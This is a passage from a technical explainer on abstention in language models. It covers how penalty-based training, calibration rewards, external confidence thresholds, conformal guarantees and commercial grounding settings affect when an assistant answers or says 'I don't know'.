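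Neither experiment shows that one model can't learn to adjust. In the work on confidence targets discussed earlier, He and colleagues trained a single model that abstains more as the stated target rises. A developer could also supply the number in a form other than text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) compares writing a risk level in the prompt with conditioning the model's output scores on it, and tests both on levels that weren't used in training. The risk in that study concerns how bad a model's worst outputs are, not whether it should abstain, so its results don't directly carry over to abstention thresholds.

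### How training can end in silence

A model can also learn never to answer. Suppose the shop's assistant starts training with a penalty of 9 and answers everything, which loses 2.2 points per question on average. It could improve by learning to tell the 40 easy questions from the other 60, or by saying "I don't know" more often to every question. The second is quicker to learn because the same change applies to all 100 questions.

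Answering easy questions earns points, which should eventually lead the assistant to answer again, but it can learn this only from the answers it gives. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that if the model answers with probability P, training changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand.

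Developers usually limit such drift by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. Che and colleagues prove that the standard penalty, called a KL penalty, doesn't help here, because its pull toward answering shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −2.2 toward zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will think training is going well.

In the paper's mathematical model, this collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, different questions must share the same mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and the AI model must choose between answering and abstaining during training.

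They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when made to answer. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones, which showed that the losses on the hard questions had caused it to stop.

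A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and almost never answered for about 6,000 more. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but this was a single run, and few developers would wait that long for a model that appeared to have stopped answering. Both models chose between answering and refusing with their first word, and Che and colleagues didn't test refusals in free text.

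GRPO, a common training algorithm, can also erase the penalty. It generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model that almost always abstains gives seven abstentions and one answer. The answer's adjusted reward is then √7, or about 2.6, if it is correct, and −2.6 if it is wrong. The size of the original penalty makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

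A model in this state would receive the same adjustments at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, so it couldn't learn to treat them differently. This may have contributed to the result of Wu, Liu and colleagues, who used GRPO for the version with the threshold in the prompt. It can't explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because they used a variant that leaves out the division.

High penalties don't always cause collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, and it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Che and colleagues note that reported successes with this kind of reward used a penalty of 1, and may have used questions on which answering everything didn't lose points.

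Near-total abstention can also be the right policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on medical exam questions with a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6% of them. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 91% accuracy, and none of their medical models got more than 87% of its answers right. A developer can tell sensible refusal from a collapse by making the model answer the questions it declined and checking how many it gets right.

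### Teaching the decision by example

A developer can avoid these problems with rewards by training the model on examples of when to answer. Moon did this with OLMo 3 7B, one of the small models in the wording tests, by training adapters (small sets of added weights) on 2,276 trivia questions. To label the examples, Moon rescaled the model's P(True) to match its accuracy. With the adapters, the model learned to answer when its rescaled P(True) was above the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Each training prompt contained a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, an instruction never to abstain, or no rule.

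Coverage should fall as the threshold rises, but the model answered 17% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. It had seen 0.5 in training but not 0.3. Coverage then fell to 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9. These figures are averages over three training runs. On separate trivia questions, the model answered about as often as its training examples had at the two trained thresholds. It seems to have learned how to respond to those two thresholds, but not how coverage should vary with the threshold in general.

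The training examples may be partly responsible. Only 3.3% of those with a threshold of 0.9 showed the model giving an answer, so one of the model's two settings was nearly "always abstain". Moon therefore trained another adapter with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Stated threshold | Coverage after training at 0.5 and 0.9 | Coverage after training at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
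| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

This version was much more consistent. It declined a question at a lower threshold but answered it at a higher one on 0.1% of the questions, down from 14.6%. At 0.4 and 0.6, thresholds it had not been trained on, it scored 0.084 and 0.048 points per question above the always-abstain baseline. At 0.75 it was no better than the baseline.

It also failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. At an untrained threshold such as 0.6, the model's decisions should have matched the training rule for 0.6 better than the rule for a neighboring trained threshold, but they didn't at any untrained threshold. Training with more thresholds still looks promising, but this version also had 50% more training examples and Moon trained it only once, so it isn't certain which change helped.

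Both adapters abstained less often when the prompt changed. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the first adapter's coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to between 93% and 94%, and the second adapter's coverage to 93%. When the prompt stated a penalty instead of a threshold, the first adapter answered 32% to 42% of the questions and didn't answer less as the penalty rose. Its abstentions apparently depended on the exact form of the training prompts. An operator who added a routine request for short replies would remove almost all of the protection the training had provided.

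The first method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At 0.75, a threshold not used in training, the trained model scored 0.088 points per question, while the original model scored −0.054. Its training data included more examples of answering at strict thresholds, with 29.0% of the examples at 0.9 showing an answer. The Qwen model also benefited from labels based on its own confidence, whereas labels from another model had worked about as well as its own for OLMo 3. This suggests that the Qwen model learned something about its own knowledge, while OLMo 3 learned mainly which questions are hard in general. The Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions, but it shows that OLMo 3's failure doesn't extend to every model.

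### A few fixed modes instead of a dial

If a model follows a threshold best when it has been trained on it, a developer could offer a few fixed modes and train and test each one. The separate models from the MATH experiment are examples of what such modes might look like.

| Penalty in training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
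| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The models trained with penalties of 1 and 2 behave so similarly that a user would hardly notice the difference. Mohamadi and colleagues scored all five models at all five penalties. The model trained for the penalty scored highest at three of them, and a model trained for a neighboring penalty scored highest at the other two. Their scores also imply that offering only the models trained at 1 and 10 would have been enough, because at every penalty the better of those two came within about 0.013 points per question of the best of all five. Offering only one of the two would have been much worse. At a penalty of 10, the model trained at 1 scored 0.233 and the model trained at 10 scored 0.392.

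For these problems, a user would lose very little by choosing between "normal" and "strict" instead of setting an exact number. Other subjects may need more modes or different ones. On the medical questions, coverage was 54% for the model trained with a penalty of 1, 21% at 2 and 7% at 5, while in mathematics it was still 87% at 5. A user therefore can't learn much from a label such as "strict" about how often the assistant will answer, and an operator would have to measure each mode on its own questions.

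The medical experiment also confirms that the training produced these differences. Before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 slightly lowered the model's abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when it should have increased it.

Stricter modes withhold many correct answers. The model trained with a penalty of 10 usually abstained on 878 of the MATH problems, and the model trained without a penalty got 75% of those right. Declining them as a group was still better at a penalty of 10, because the wrong answers would have lost far more than the correct ones gained. But a user who chose "strict" without needing it would lose those correct answers for little benefit.

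An operator can recover some of them by using the models in sequence, which Mohamadi and colleagues call cascading. Each question goes first to the strictest model and, if that model abstains, to the next strictest. On the MATH problems, stopping after the two strictest models gave 82.6% correct and 5.4% wrong answers. Using all five gave 90.0% correct and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. The operator could offer the stopping point as the setting, which provides several levels of caution without requiring any model to interpret a number.

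The drawback of using separate models is having to train, store and update them all. Adapters could reduce this burden, since the modes would share most of their weights. With separate models, the setting no longer depends on how a model responds to a threshold in the prompt. The model's readiness to abstain could still depend on other wording, as Moon's adapters show.

### Training the confidence figure instead

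Another approach is to train the model to always answer and to give an accurate confidence figure with each answer. Software applies the threshold afterwards, without the model ever seeing it, so a user can choose any value without retraining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls its version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

RLCR gives 1 point for a correct answer and then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong). The average score is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. For example, if the shop's assistant has a 70% chance of being right about a fuse, it averages 0.49 points by stating 70%, 0.43 by stating 95% and 0.45 by stating 50%.

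Wu, Liu and colleagues derived the same formula by starting from the threshold. They supposed that software would apply a threshold to the model's stated confidence, treated every possible threshold as equally likely, and averaged the resulting rewards after rescaling them to keep the penalties finite. An answer with a stated confidence therefore counts toward the reward at every threshold, whereas a response to a prompt that contains a threshold is scored only at that one. In the latter case, the model may also abstain, which doesn't reveal whether it would have been right.

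Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, wouldn't reliably encourage correct answers. A model that was right half the time and stated 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the Brier score, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

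Che and colleagues recommend giving the correctness reward more weight than the Brier score, because with equal weights the model gains very little from small improvements on questions it almost always gets wrong. They also show that this approach avoids the collapse into silence because the model has to answer every question during training, so it keeps learning whether its answers are correct. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and applied the threshold afterwards, coverage of the easier questions rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the model's confidence from its internal state and didn't test confidence stated in words.

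MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that RLCR reduced the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 90% without reducing its accuracy, including on question sets it wasn't trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

Wu, Liu and colleagues found large gains too. They also tried taking the confidence from the critic, a second network that, during training, predicts how much reward a response will earn. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

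| Model | Correct when it always answers | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Trained with an ordinary reward | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Trained with the averaged reward | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Confidence taken from the critic | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The small trained model ranked its own answers better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. This skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, training with the averaged reward lowered the calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, but the model knew only 6% of the answers. With a threshold of 0.5, 54% of its decisions to answer or abstain would have been right. Withheld correct answers could account for at most 6 percentage points of the remaining 46%, so the model would have answered at least 40%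 of the questions incorrectly. An operator therefore can't assume that a confidence figure trained on one kind of question will work with a threshold on another.

Training a model to state its confidence can fail by making the stated confidence too uniform for a threshold to be useful. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state the rescaled P(True) as its confidence, using examples instead of rewards, and in two of three runs the model stated 29% for almost every answer. The same training worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where applying a threshold of 0.75 to the stated confidence scored 0.074 points per question, about as much as training the model directly to decide whether to answer.

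Researchers disagree about whether a model should learn to abstain or a later step should decide which answers to give, a question that *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also addresses. In the MATH experiment, when the penalty for errors was small, applying a threshold to a model trained in the style of RLCR worked about as well as using models trained separately for each penalty. At a penalty of 10, the model with the threshold answered 45% of the problems, while the model trained for that penalty answered 66% with almost the same share of wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues found that correct and wrong answers had overlapping confidence scores, so a threshold of 0.91 blocked many correct answers and let some wrong ones through.

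## Thresholds applied outside the model

Software can apply a threshold to any model, including one not trained to abstain. The model answers every question, and a separate score estimates whether each answer is correct. The software then shows the answer if its score is above the threshold and "I don't know" if it isn't. Wang and colleagues did this with models' stated confidence, and some deployed products offer the threshold as a setting. Because the model never receives the threshold, the result depends on how well the score predicts correctness rather than on whether the model can follow a threshold.

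### Where the score comes from

The choice of score depends partly on the operator's access to the model. An operator who uses a model through an API receives its text and sometimes its token probabilities, but not its internal activations.

| Score | How the software gets it | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Reads how probable the model found the words of its answer | Word probabilities | Almost none |
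| P(True) | Asks the model in a new prompt whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of "true" | Word probabilities | One short query |
| Agreement between samples | Has the model answer again several times and compares the meanings | Text only | About ten more answers, plus the comparisons |
| Probe | Runs a small classifier on the model's activations | Internal activations, and labelled answers to train the classifier | Almost none |
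| Verbal confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | Text only | One or more queries |

Semantic entropy is a common measure of agreement. The software groups the sampled answers by meaning, calculates each group's share p, and adds up −p ln p over the groups. Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant answers a fuse question ten times, with eight answers of 13 amps and two of 16. The entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all differed. It would also be 0 if all ten gave the same wrong answer, so semantic entropy can't detect errors the model makes consistently.

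*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares the first four scores in the table on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Log-probability takes the least compute but performed worst. When the software withheld a fixed share of each model's answers, an average of 59% of the answers it withheld using log-probability were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy. The probe was the most consistent of the four, although semantic entropy did better in some cases.

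Verbal confidence works with any model, but the stated figures often vary too little for a threshold to have much effect. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the facts they needed for each of 817 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each fact. The system let a model answer only if its average confidence reached the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the stated figures were concentrated at the top of the scale. At 0.9, coverage was 87.6% and accuracy on answered questions was 89.7%, compared with 86.9% when the models had to answer everything. The models had correctly answered about 69% of the withheld questions when they had to answer them.

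The same threshold of 0.9 gave an answered accuracy of only 67% on a second set of 300 questions, which five of the models answered in their own words. Şenol accordingly treats the threshold as a setting to tune by its results, not as a probability. (The main test may also separate models poorly. Without the threshold, Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5 got almost the same share right, which is surprising for models of such different strength.)

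### Why coverage can only fall as the threshold rises

The software shows every answer that scores above a threshold t. Any score above 0.9 is also above 0.5, so every answer it shows at 0.9 also appears at 0.5. Raising the threshold therefore can't increase coverage or turn an abstention into an answer. An external threshold passes both of Moon's checks automatically, as long as the answers and their scores stay the same. If the software drew new samples at each visit, a question near the threshold could get an answer one day and an abstention the next.

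The shop could use a threshold to control coverage even if the score didn't predict which answers were correct, but this wouldn't make the answers shown any more accurate. Suppose the software gave each answer a random number between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.9, it would show about 10 of the original 100 answers, about 7 correct and 3 wrong, the same proportions as before. With an error penalty of 9, it would score about −22.

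Moon tested an external threshold on P(True) with the 12 small model versions and 500 questions from the wording experiments. Raw P(True) was much too high, so Moon first rescaled it using answers labelled right or wrong. The method, isotonic regression, estimates the share of correct answers at each level of P(True) and never lets the estimate fall as P(True) rises. The table compares this threshold with the prompt containing the "I abstain" line. Scores are points per 100 questions on the penalty scale, where never answering earns 0.

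| Threshold | External: coverage | External: accuracy | External: score | "I abstain" line: coverage | "I abstain" line: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 18 | 7% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 5 | 9% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 1 | 8% | −5 |

Coverage responded strongly to the external threshold, which did better in all 12 versions at 0.5. At the stricter settings, the differences are so small that regrading two or three replies per model would erase them. Software that showed exactly the correct answers would have scored about 47 at every threshold, so even the best result fell well short of what the models knew. Moon also found no clear sign that P(True) picked better questions to answer than the models did with the "I abstain" line. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

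For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, raw P(True) scored −89 points per 100 questions. Rescaling it with 100 labelled answers raised the score to −4, with 200 to +2, and with all 2,540 to +4. An operator therefore needs some labelled answers, but a few hundred provide most of the benefit.

### Comparison with models trained to abstain

An external threshold is easier to adjust than a trained habit of abstaining, but it might make worse decisions about when to abstain. To find out, researchers have to compare the two at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also get 99% right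 if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

The researchers therefore use matched coverage. A model trained to abstain answers some fixed share of the questions, say 70%. They set the external threshold so that the software also shows 70% of its answers, then compare the error rates. They also split the error rate into two abilities:

error rate = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

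Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is the coverage. The answering ability, A, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. The distinguishing ability, D, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model would have got wrong.

The shop's assistant gets 32 of 100 questions wrong when it answers them all. With a threshold of 0.5, it declines 30 questions, 21 of which it would have got wrong, so D is 0.7. Nobody has retrained it, so A is 0. The error rate is 0.457 − 0 − 0.300 = 0.157, or 11 wrong answers out of 70. If retraining then corrected 7 of those 11 answers, A would be 0.1 and the error rate would fall to 0.057, although the assistant would still abstain on the same questions.

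TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, had lower average error rates than an external threshold applied to the untrained models. But its distinguishing ability averaged 84.3%, while an external threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers, which doesn't require training in abstention.

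The researchers' method, Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), therefore trains the model only to answer correctly and leaves abstention to an external threshold. They compared it with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, which all train models to abstain. R-Tuning uses examples to teach a model to say whether it is sure, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The table shows error rates at matched coverage, averaged over the three models and three sets of questions.

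| Trained method | Its error rate | External threshold, untrained model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (mean of three versions) | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The last two columns use a probe as the score. Before rounding, TAPS led R-Tuning by 8.1 points, TruthRL by 1.5 and UCPO by 9.4. The lead over TruthRL is not reliable. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was 5 points lower. It was slightly worse on the other two models.

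When results are nearly tied, the external threshold is still the better choice if the operator needs to change the setting. The three versions of TruthRL gave abstentions different rewards, but in eight of nine cases their coverage differed by less than 5 points. A further experiment with five rewards shows why the reward is hard to tune. When an abstention received the same reward as an error, the model answered nearly everything. Raising the reward for abstention slightly made coverage drop suddenly, and further changes had little effect. Software can withhold more of the model's answers afterwards, but it can't recover those the model declined to give.

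TAPS needs maintenance, however. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe kept working because the researchers retrained it on each new version of the model, so an operator will probably have to redo the scoring after a model update.

These results cover small models and short factual questions. They also leave open whether thresholds work as well as training at high penalties, where training a model to abstain did better in the MATH experiment. The threshold in that experiment used the model's stated confidence, not a probe, so the choice of score may explain part of the difference.

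### When users' questions change

Moon's main results come from rescaling P(True) with labels from the same set of questions used for testing. Moon also fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the software showed 29% of the answers and scored −26 points per 100 questions, far worse than never answering. The "I abstain" line scored +2 on the same questions. From PopQA to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but safe: the software showed 11% of the answers and scored +6.

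The problem was the position of the cut-off. The same P(True) corresponded to a higher chance of being correct on TriviaQA than on PopQA, so a cut-off strict enough for TriviaQA was too lenient for PopQA. The ranking of the answers wasn't the cause, since rescaling doesn't change their order.

This could easily happen to the shop if it fitted the rescaling on a year of questions about dishwashers, then started selling imported ovens that the model knows little about. The rescaled figures could be far too high for the new questions, but coverage might stay about the same, so the shop's dashboard would not show the problem. The shop would have to check the answers themselves, for example by having staff label a sample each month and whenever the product range changes.

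If the shop can't keep its labels current, it should fit the rescaling on its harder questions. It would then lose some correct answers on the easy ones, but that does less harm than wrong answers when errors are serious. The shop could also use the labels to choose between whole prompts. With TriviaQA labels and a threshold of 0.75, Moon chose the "I abstain" line this way for 11 of the 12 versions, and the method beat the transferred threshold. It did worse at 0.5, so it isn't a general solution.

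### Setting a maximum error rate

An operator may prefer to set a maximum error rate among the answers shown, such as 10%, and let software find the cut-off. The score doesn't need rescaling, because the cut-off can be on any scale, but the software needs labelled data however good the score is. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score can rank errors well without guaranteeing the error rate of the selected answers.

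*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple procedure:

1. Have the model answer a set of past questions, and label each answer as right or wrong.
2. For each possible cut-off, calculate the error rate among the answers that would pass it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound for that rate, which allows for luck in the sample.
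4. Choose the most permissive cut-off whose upper bound is within the maximum.

Suppose the shop wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong and uses 95% confidence bounds. On its original 100 questions, a strict cut-off passes 40 answers, of which 2 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the upper bound on the error rate is about 15%, so the shop would have to withhold every answer. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, 20 of 400 answers are wrong and the upper bound is about 7%, so the shop can use the strict cut-off. The next cut-off passes 700 answers, but 110 of them (about 16%) are wrong, so the software keeps the strict one.

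Trying many cut-offs raises the chance that one passes by luck. The Learn Then Test framework corrects for this by treating each cut-off as a separate statistical test and requiring stronger evidence when more cut-offs are tried.

The guarantee's 95% refers to the labelled sample. If many shops followed the procedure, at most 5% would end up with a cut-off that exceeds the maximum. The 10% refers to the average over future questions, not to each question or topic. The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds if the shop's questions change as in the oven example.

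### A worked case: declining programming tasks

Programming suits these methods because tests can label answers automatically. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used Learn Then Test to decide when a model should decline a programming task. They tested four open code models on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (nearly 1,000).

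CodeRefuser has the model write 64 programs and 64 test inputs for each task. It runs the programs and groups those that produce the same outputs. If one group contains a large enough share of the programs, the system accepts the task. It also discards inputs that make many programs crash or produce widely different outputs, because such inputs are often invalid. For example, a request for the Fibonacci number at position −1 could make three good programs behave in three different ways.

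The researchers set the cut-off using tasks that came with reliable tests. They counted a task as failed if three attempts would all be wrong. If c of n sampled programs are correct, the chance of this is the number of ways to pick three wrong programs divided by the number of ways to pick any three. With ten programs, the chance is 17% if four are correct and 29% if three are. They set a tolerance of 20% with 90% confidence.

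The quality of the score determined how many tasks the system had to decline. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the system had to decline about 30% of the tasks to keep risk within the tolerance when it used the agreement score. When it used perplexity, a score based on word probabilities alone, it had to decline more than 80%, so an operator would find that score nearly useless.

The tolerance is also more lenient than it sounds. A model with a 58% chance of failing each of three independent attempts has only about a 20% chance of failing all three. The method also bounds the average risk over all tasks, counting each declined task as zero. A system that declined 80% of the tasks would stay within a 20% tolerance even if it failed every task it accepted. This is an extreme case, and most accepted tasks had measured risks within the tolerance. But an operator who wants to cap the error rate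 among the answers shown has to check that the method bounds that rate.

Zhou and colleagues also set the cut-offs on MBPP and applied them to HumanEval, and they report no significant decline in performance. However, for one version of the system, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 72% to 67% with DeepSeek-Coder and from 73% to 41% with Qwen2.5-Coder, while it rose from 61% to 72% with WizardCoder. Both sets contain short Python problems, so this was a mild change compared with what an operator might face.

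### Removing single claims from long answers

For a long answer, software can withhold the doubtful claims and show the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to do this that guarantees how often all the remaining claims in an answer will be true. The operator chooses the rate, for example 80% of the time. That target is demanding because, in the earlier example of a biography with 20 independent claims, each claim would need a 98.9% chance of being true.

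The software splits each answer into claims and scores them. People label the claims in a set of past answers as true or false. For each past answer, the software finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. It then sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough to have worked for the desired share of answers, with a small allowance for sample size.

With 50 labelled past answers and a target of 80%, the software picks the 41st lowest cut-off. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its own required cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks, so the chance that the 41st is high enough is at least 41 in 51, or 80.4%. This way of ranking a new case among labelled ones is called conformal prediction. A target of 99% would need a 51st cut-off, which doesn't exist, so the software would have to remove everything. Avoiding this takes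 at least 99 labelled answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 hand-labelled answers for each of three kinds of question. The best score that didn't require knowing the truth was how often a claim reappeared in five further answers.

| Task | Gain in fully correct answers | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | From about 25% to 80% | About half |
| Search-engine questions | About 15 points | About a quarter |
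| Mathematics problems | About 15 points | About 10% |

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the software removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching. Most readers would probably prefer this to a refusal.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled answers, so a threshold chosen from a single small set can miss the target. When the researchers repeatedly split their 50 answers, using half to choose the threshold and half to test it, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An operator with 25 labelled answers and a target of 80% could easily end up near 70%.

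An empty answer also counts as fully correct, so the software can meet any target by removing everything. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) therefore describes the number of claims left as the measure of quality. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that high targets often left answers empty or uninformative, even though the models had reference texts containing the information they needed.

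Chen and colleagues also tested labelled data that don't match the new answers. When they set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. The share still missed the target when the labelled data contained too few of these claims, so an operator using this fix needs to know roughly how common they will be.

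Checking the claims needn't be expensive if the operator has reliable reference texts, such as the shop's product manuals. In the same study, a small model that judges whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as larger language models that rated the claims. (The paper puts the saving in computation at more than 100 times, though its estimates for a single pass imply about 30 times for gpt-oss-20b.)

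Removing claims one by one works less well when the claims depend on each other. If the software deletes the second step of a calculation, the third may still be true, but it no longer follows from anything the reader can see. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. The shop would need the same rule for installation instructions, where a missing step could be as harmful as a wrong one.

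## Settings in deployed assistants and who may change them

Several companies offer operators a setting for how readily an assistant answers. Most of these assistants work from the operator's own documents. When a customer asks a kitchen shop's assistant which fuse an oven needs, the software searches the shop's manuals and gives the best matching passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. A setting can filter the passages before they reach the model or check the answer after the model has written it. Only a check on the answer comes close to an abstention threshold, though it usually measures something other than the chance that the answer is correct.

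### Thresholds on the answer

The closest example is Microsoft's question answering service, which selects a stored answer to each question instead of writing one, and gives each match a confidence score. Microsoft's *Confidence score* presents the threshold as a choice between accuracy and coverage. A higher threshold leaves more questions unanswered, while a lower one lets through answers that are only loosely related to the question. The service can't invent a fuse rating, but it can return the rating for the wrong oven. Operators set the threshold separately for each request, so the shop could use a higher one for questions about fuses than for questions about colors.

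Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a "contextual grounding check" for model-written answers in Bedrock, its platform for building AI applications. The check scores each response separately for grounding, meaning how well a source text supports it, and for relevance to the user's question. If either score is below the operator's threshold, the software blocks the response and shows a preset message. AWS advises operators to base the thresholds on how much inaccuracy they can tolerate, and says a customer-facing finance application, for example, may need a high one.

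This is an external threshold, but it tests whether the retrieved text supports an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Suppose the search step retrieves the manual for the wrong oven in one case out of ten, and the two ovens take different fuses. An answer that matches its source is then correct only 90% of the time, and no grounding threshold can raise that figure. The check can also block a correct answer because the manual doesn't mention it.

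A long, rambling answer can also pass the relevance check because of a single useful part. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the software checks relevance in chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. The shop would need the Standard tier of the check, since the Classic tier doesn't support conversational uses.

IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for building business assistants, has two thresholds. The first applies before the model writes a response and measures the software's confidence that the retrieved documents answer the question. The second applies afterwards and also takes the response into account. If confidence is below either threshold, the customer sees an "I don't know" message, which the operator can reword. IBM's sample message asks the customer to rephrase the question or provide more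 details, which helps if the question was unclear but wastes the customer's time if none of the documents has the answer.

These thresholds work only in what IBM calls classic mode, in which the knowledge base produces the answer. In the newer dynamic mode, the knowledge base passes the search results to the assistant, which decides how to use them, and the software ignores both thresholds. Dynamic mode is now the default, and IBM recommends it for speed and flexibility unless an operator needs ready-made answers. IBM's sample configuration sets both thresholds to "Low" without selecting classic mode. If the default works as documented, those settings would have no effect for an operator who copied the sample.

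Even where the thresholds work, IBM doesn't always encourage operators to set them strictly. *Creating an assistant and configuring conversational search*, its guide to building demonstrations and pilots for mainframe users, recommends "Lowest" for both thresholds and lists this among the settings "proven to work well", but gives no results. One of its sample instructions to the model ends with "DO NOT guess the answer". An operator who followed both suggestions would be relying mainly on a general instruction for caution, which is a poor substitute for a tested threshold.

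### Filters on the documents

Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft service for connecting a model to a company's documents, has a "strictness" setting that filters documents by their similarity to the user's question. It does not set a threshold on answers, despite what the name suggests. The service turns the conversation into search queries and retrieves passages. It then discards those that fail the strictness filter, ranks the rest, and gives the top few to the model.

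A filter of this kind can prevent errors by removing passages that would distract the model, but it can also remove the passage that contains the answer. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* lists this as a possible cause when the assistant wrongly reports that the information isn't in the documents, and suggests lowering the strictness setting.

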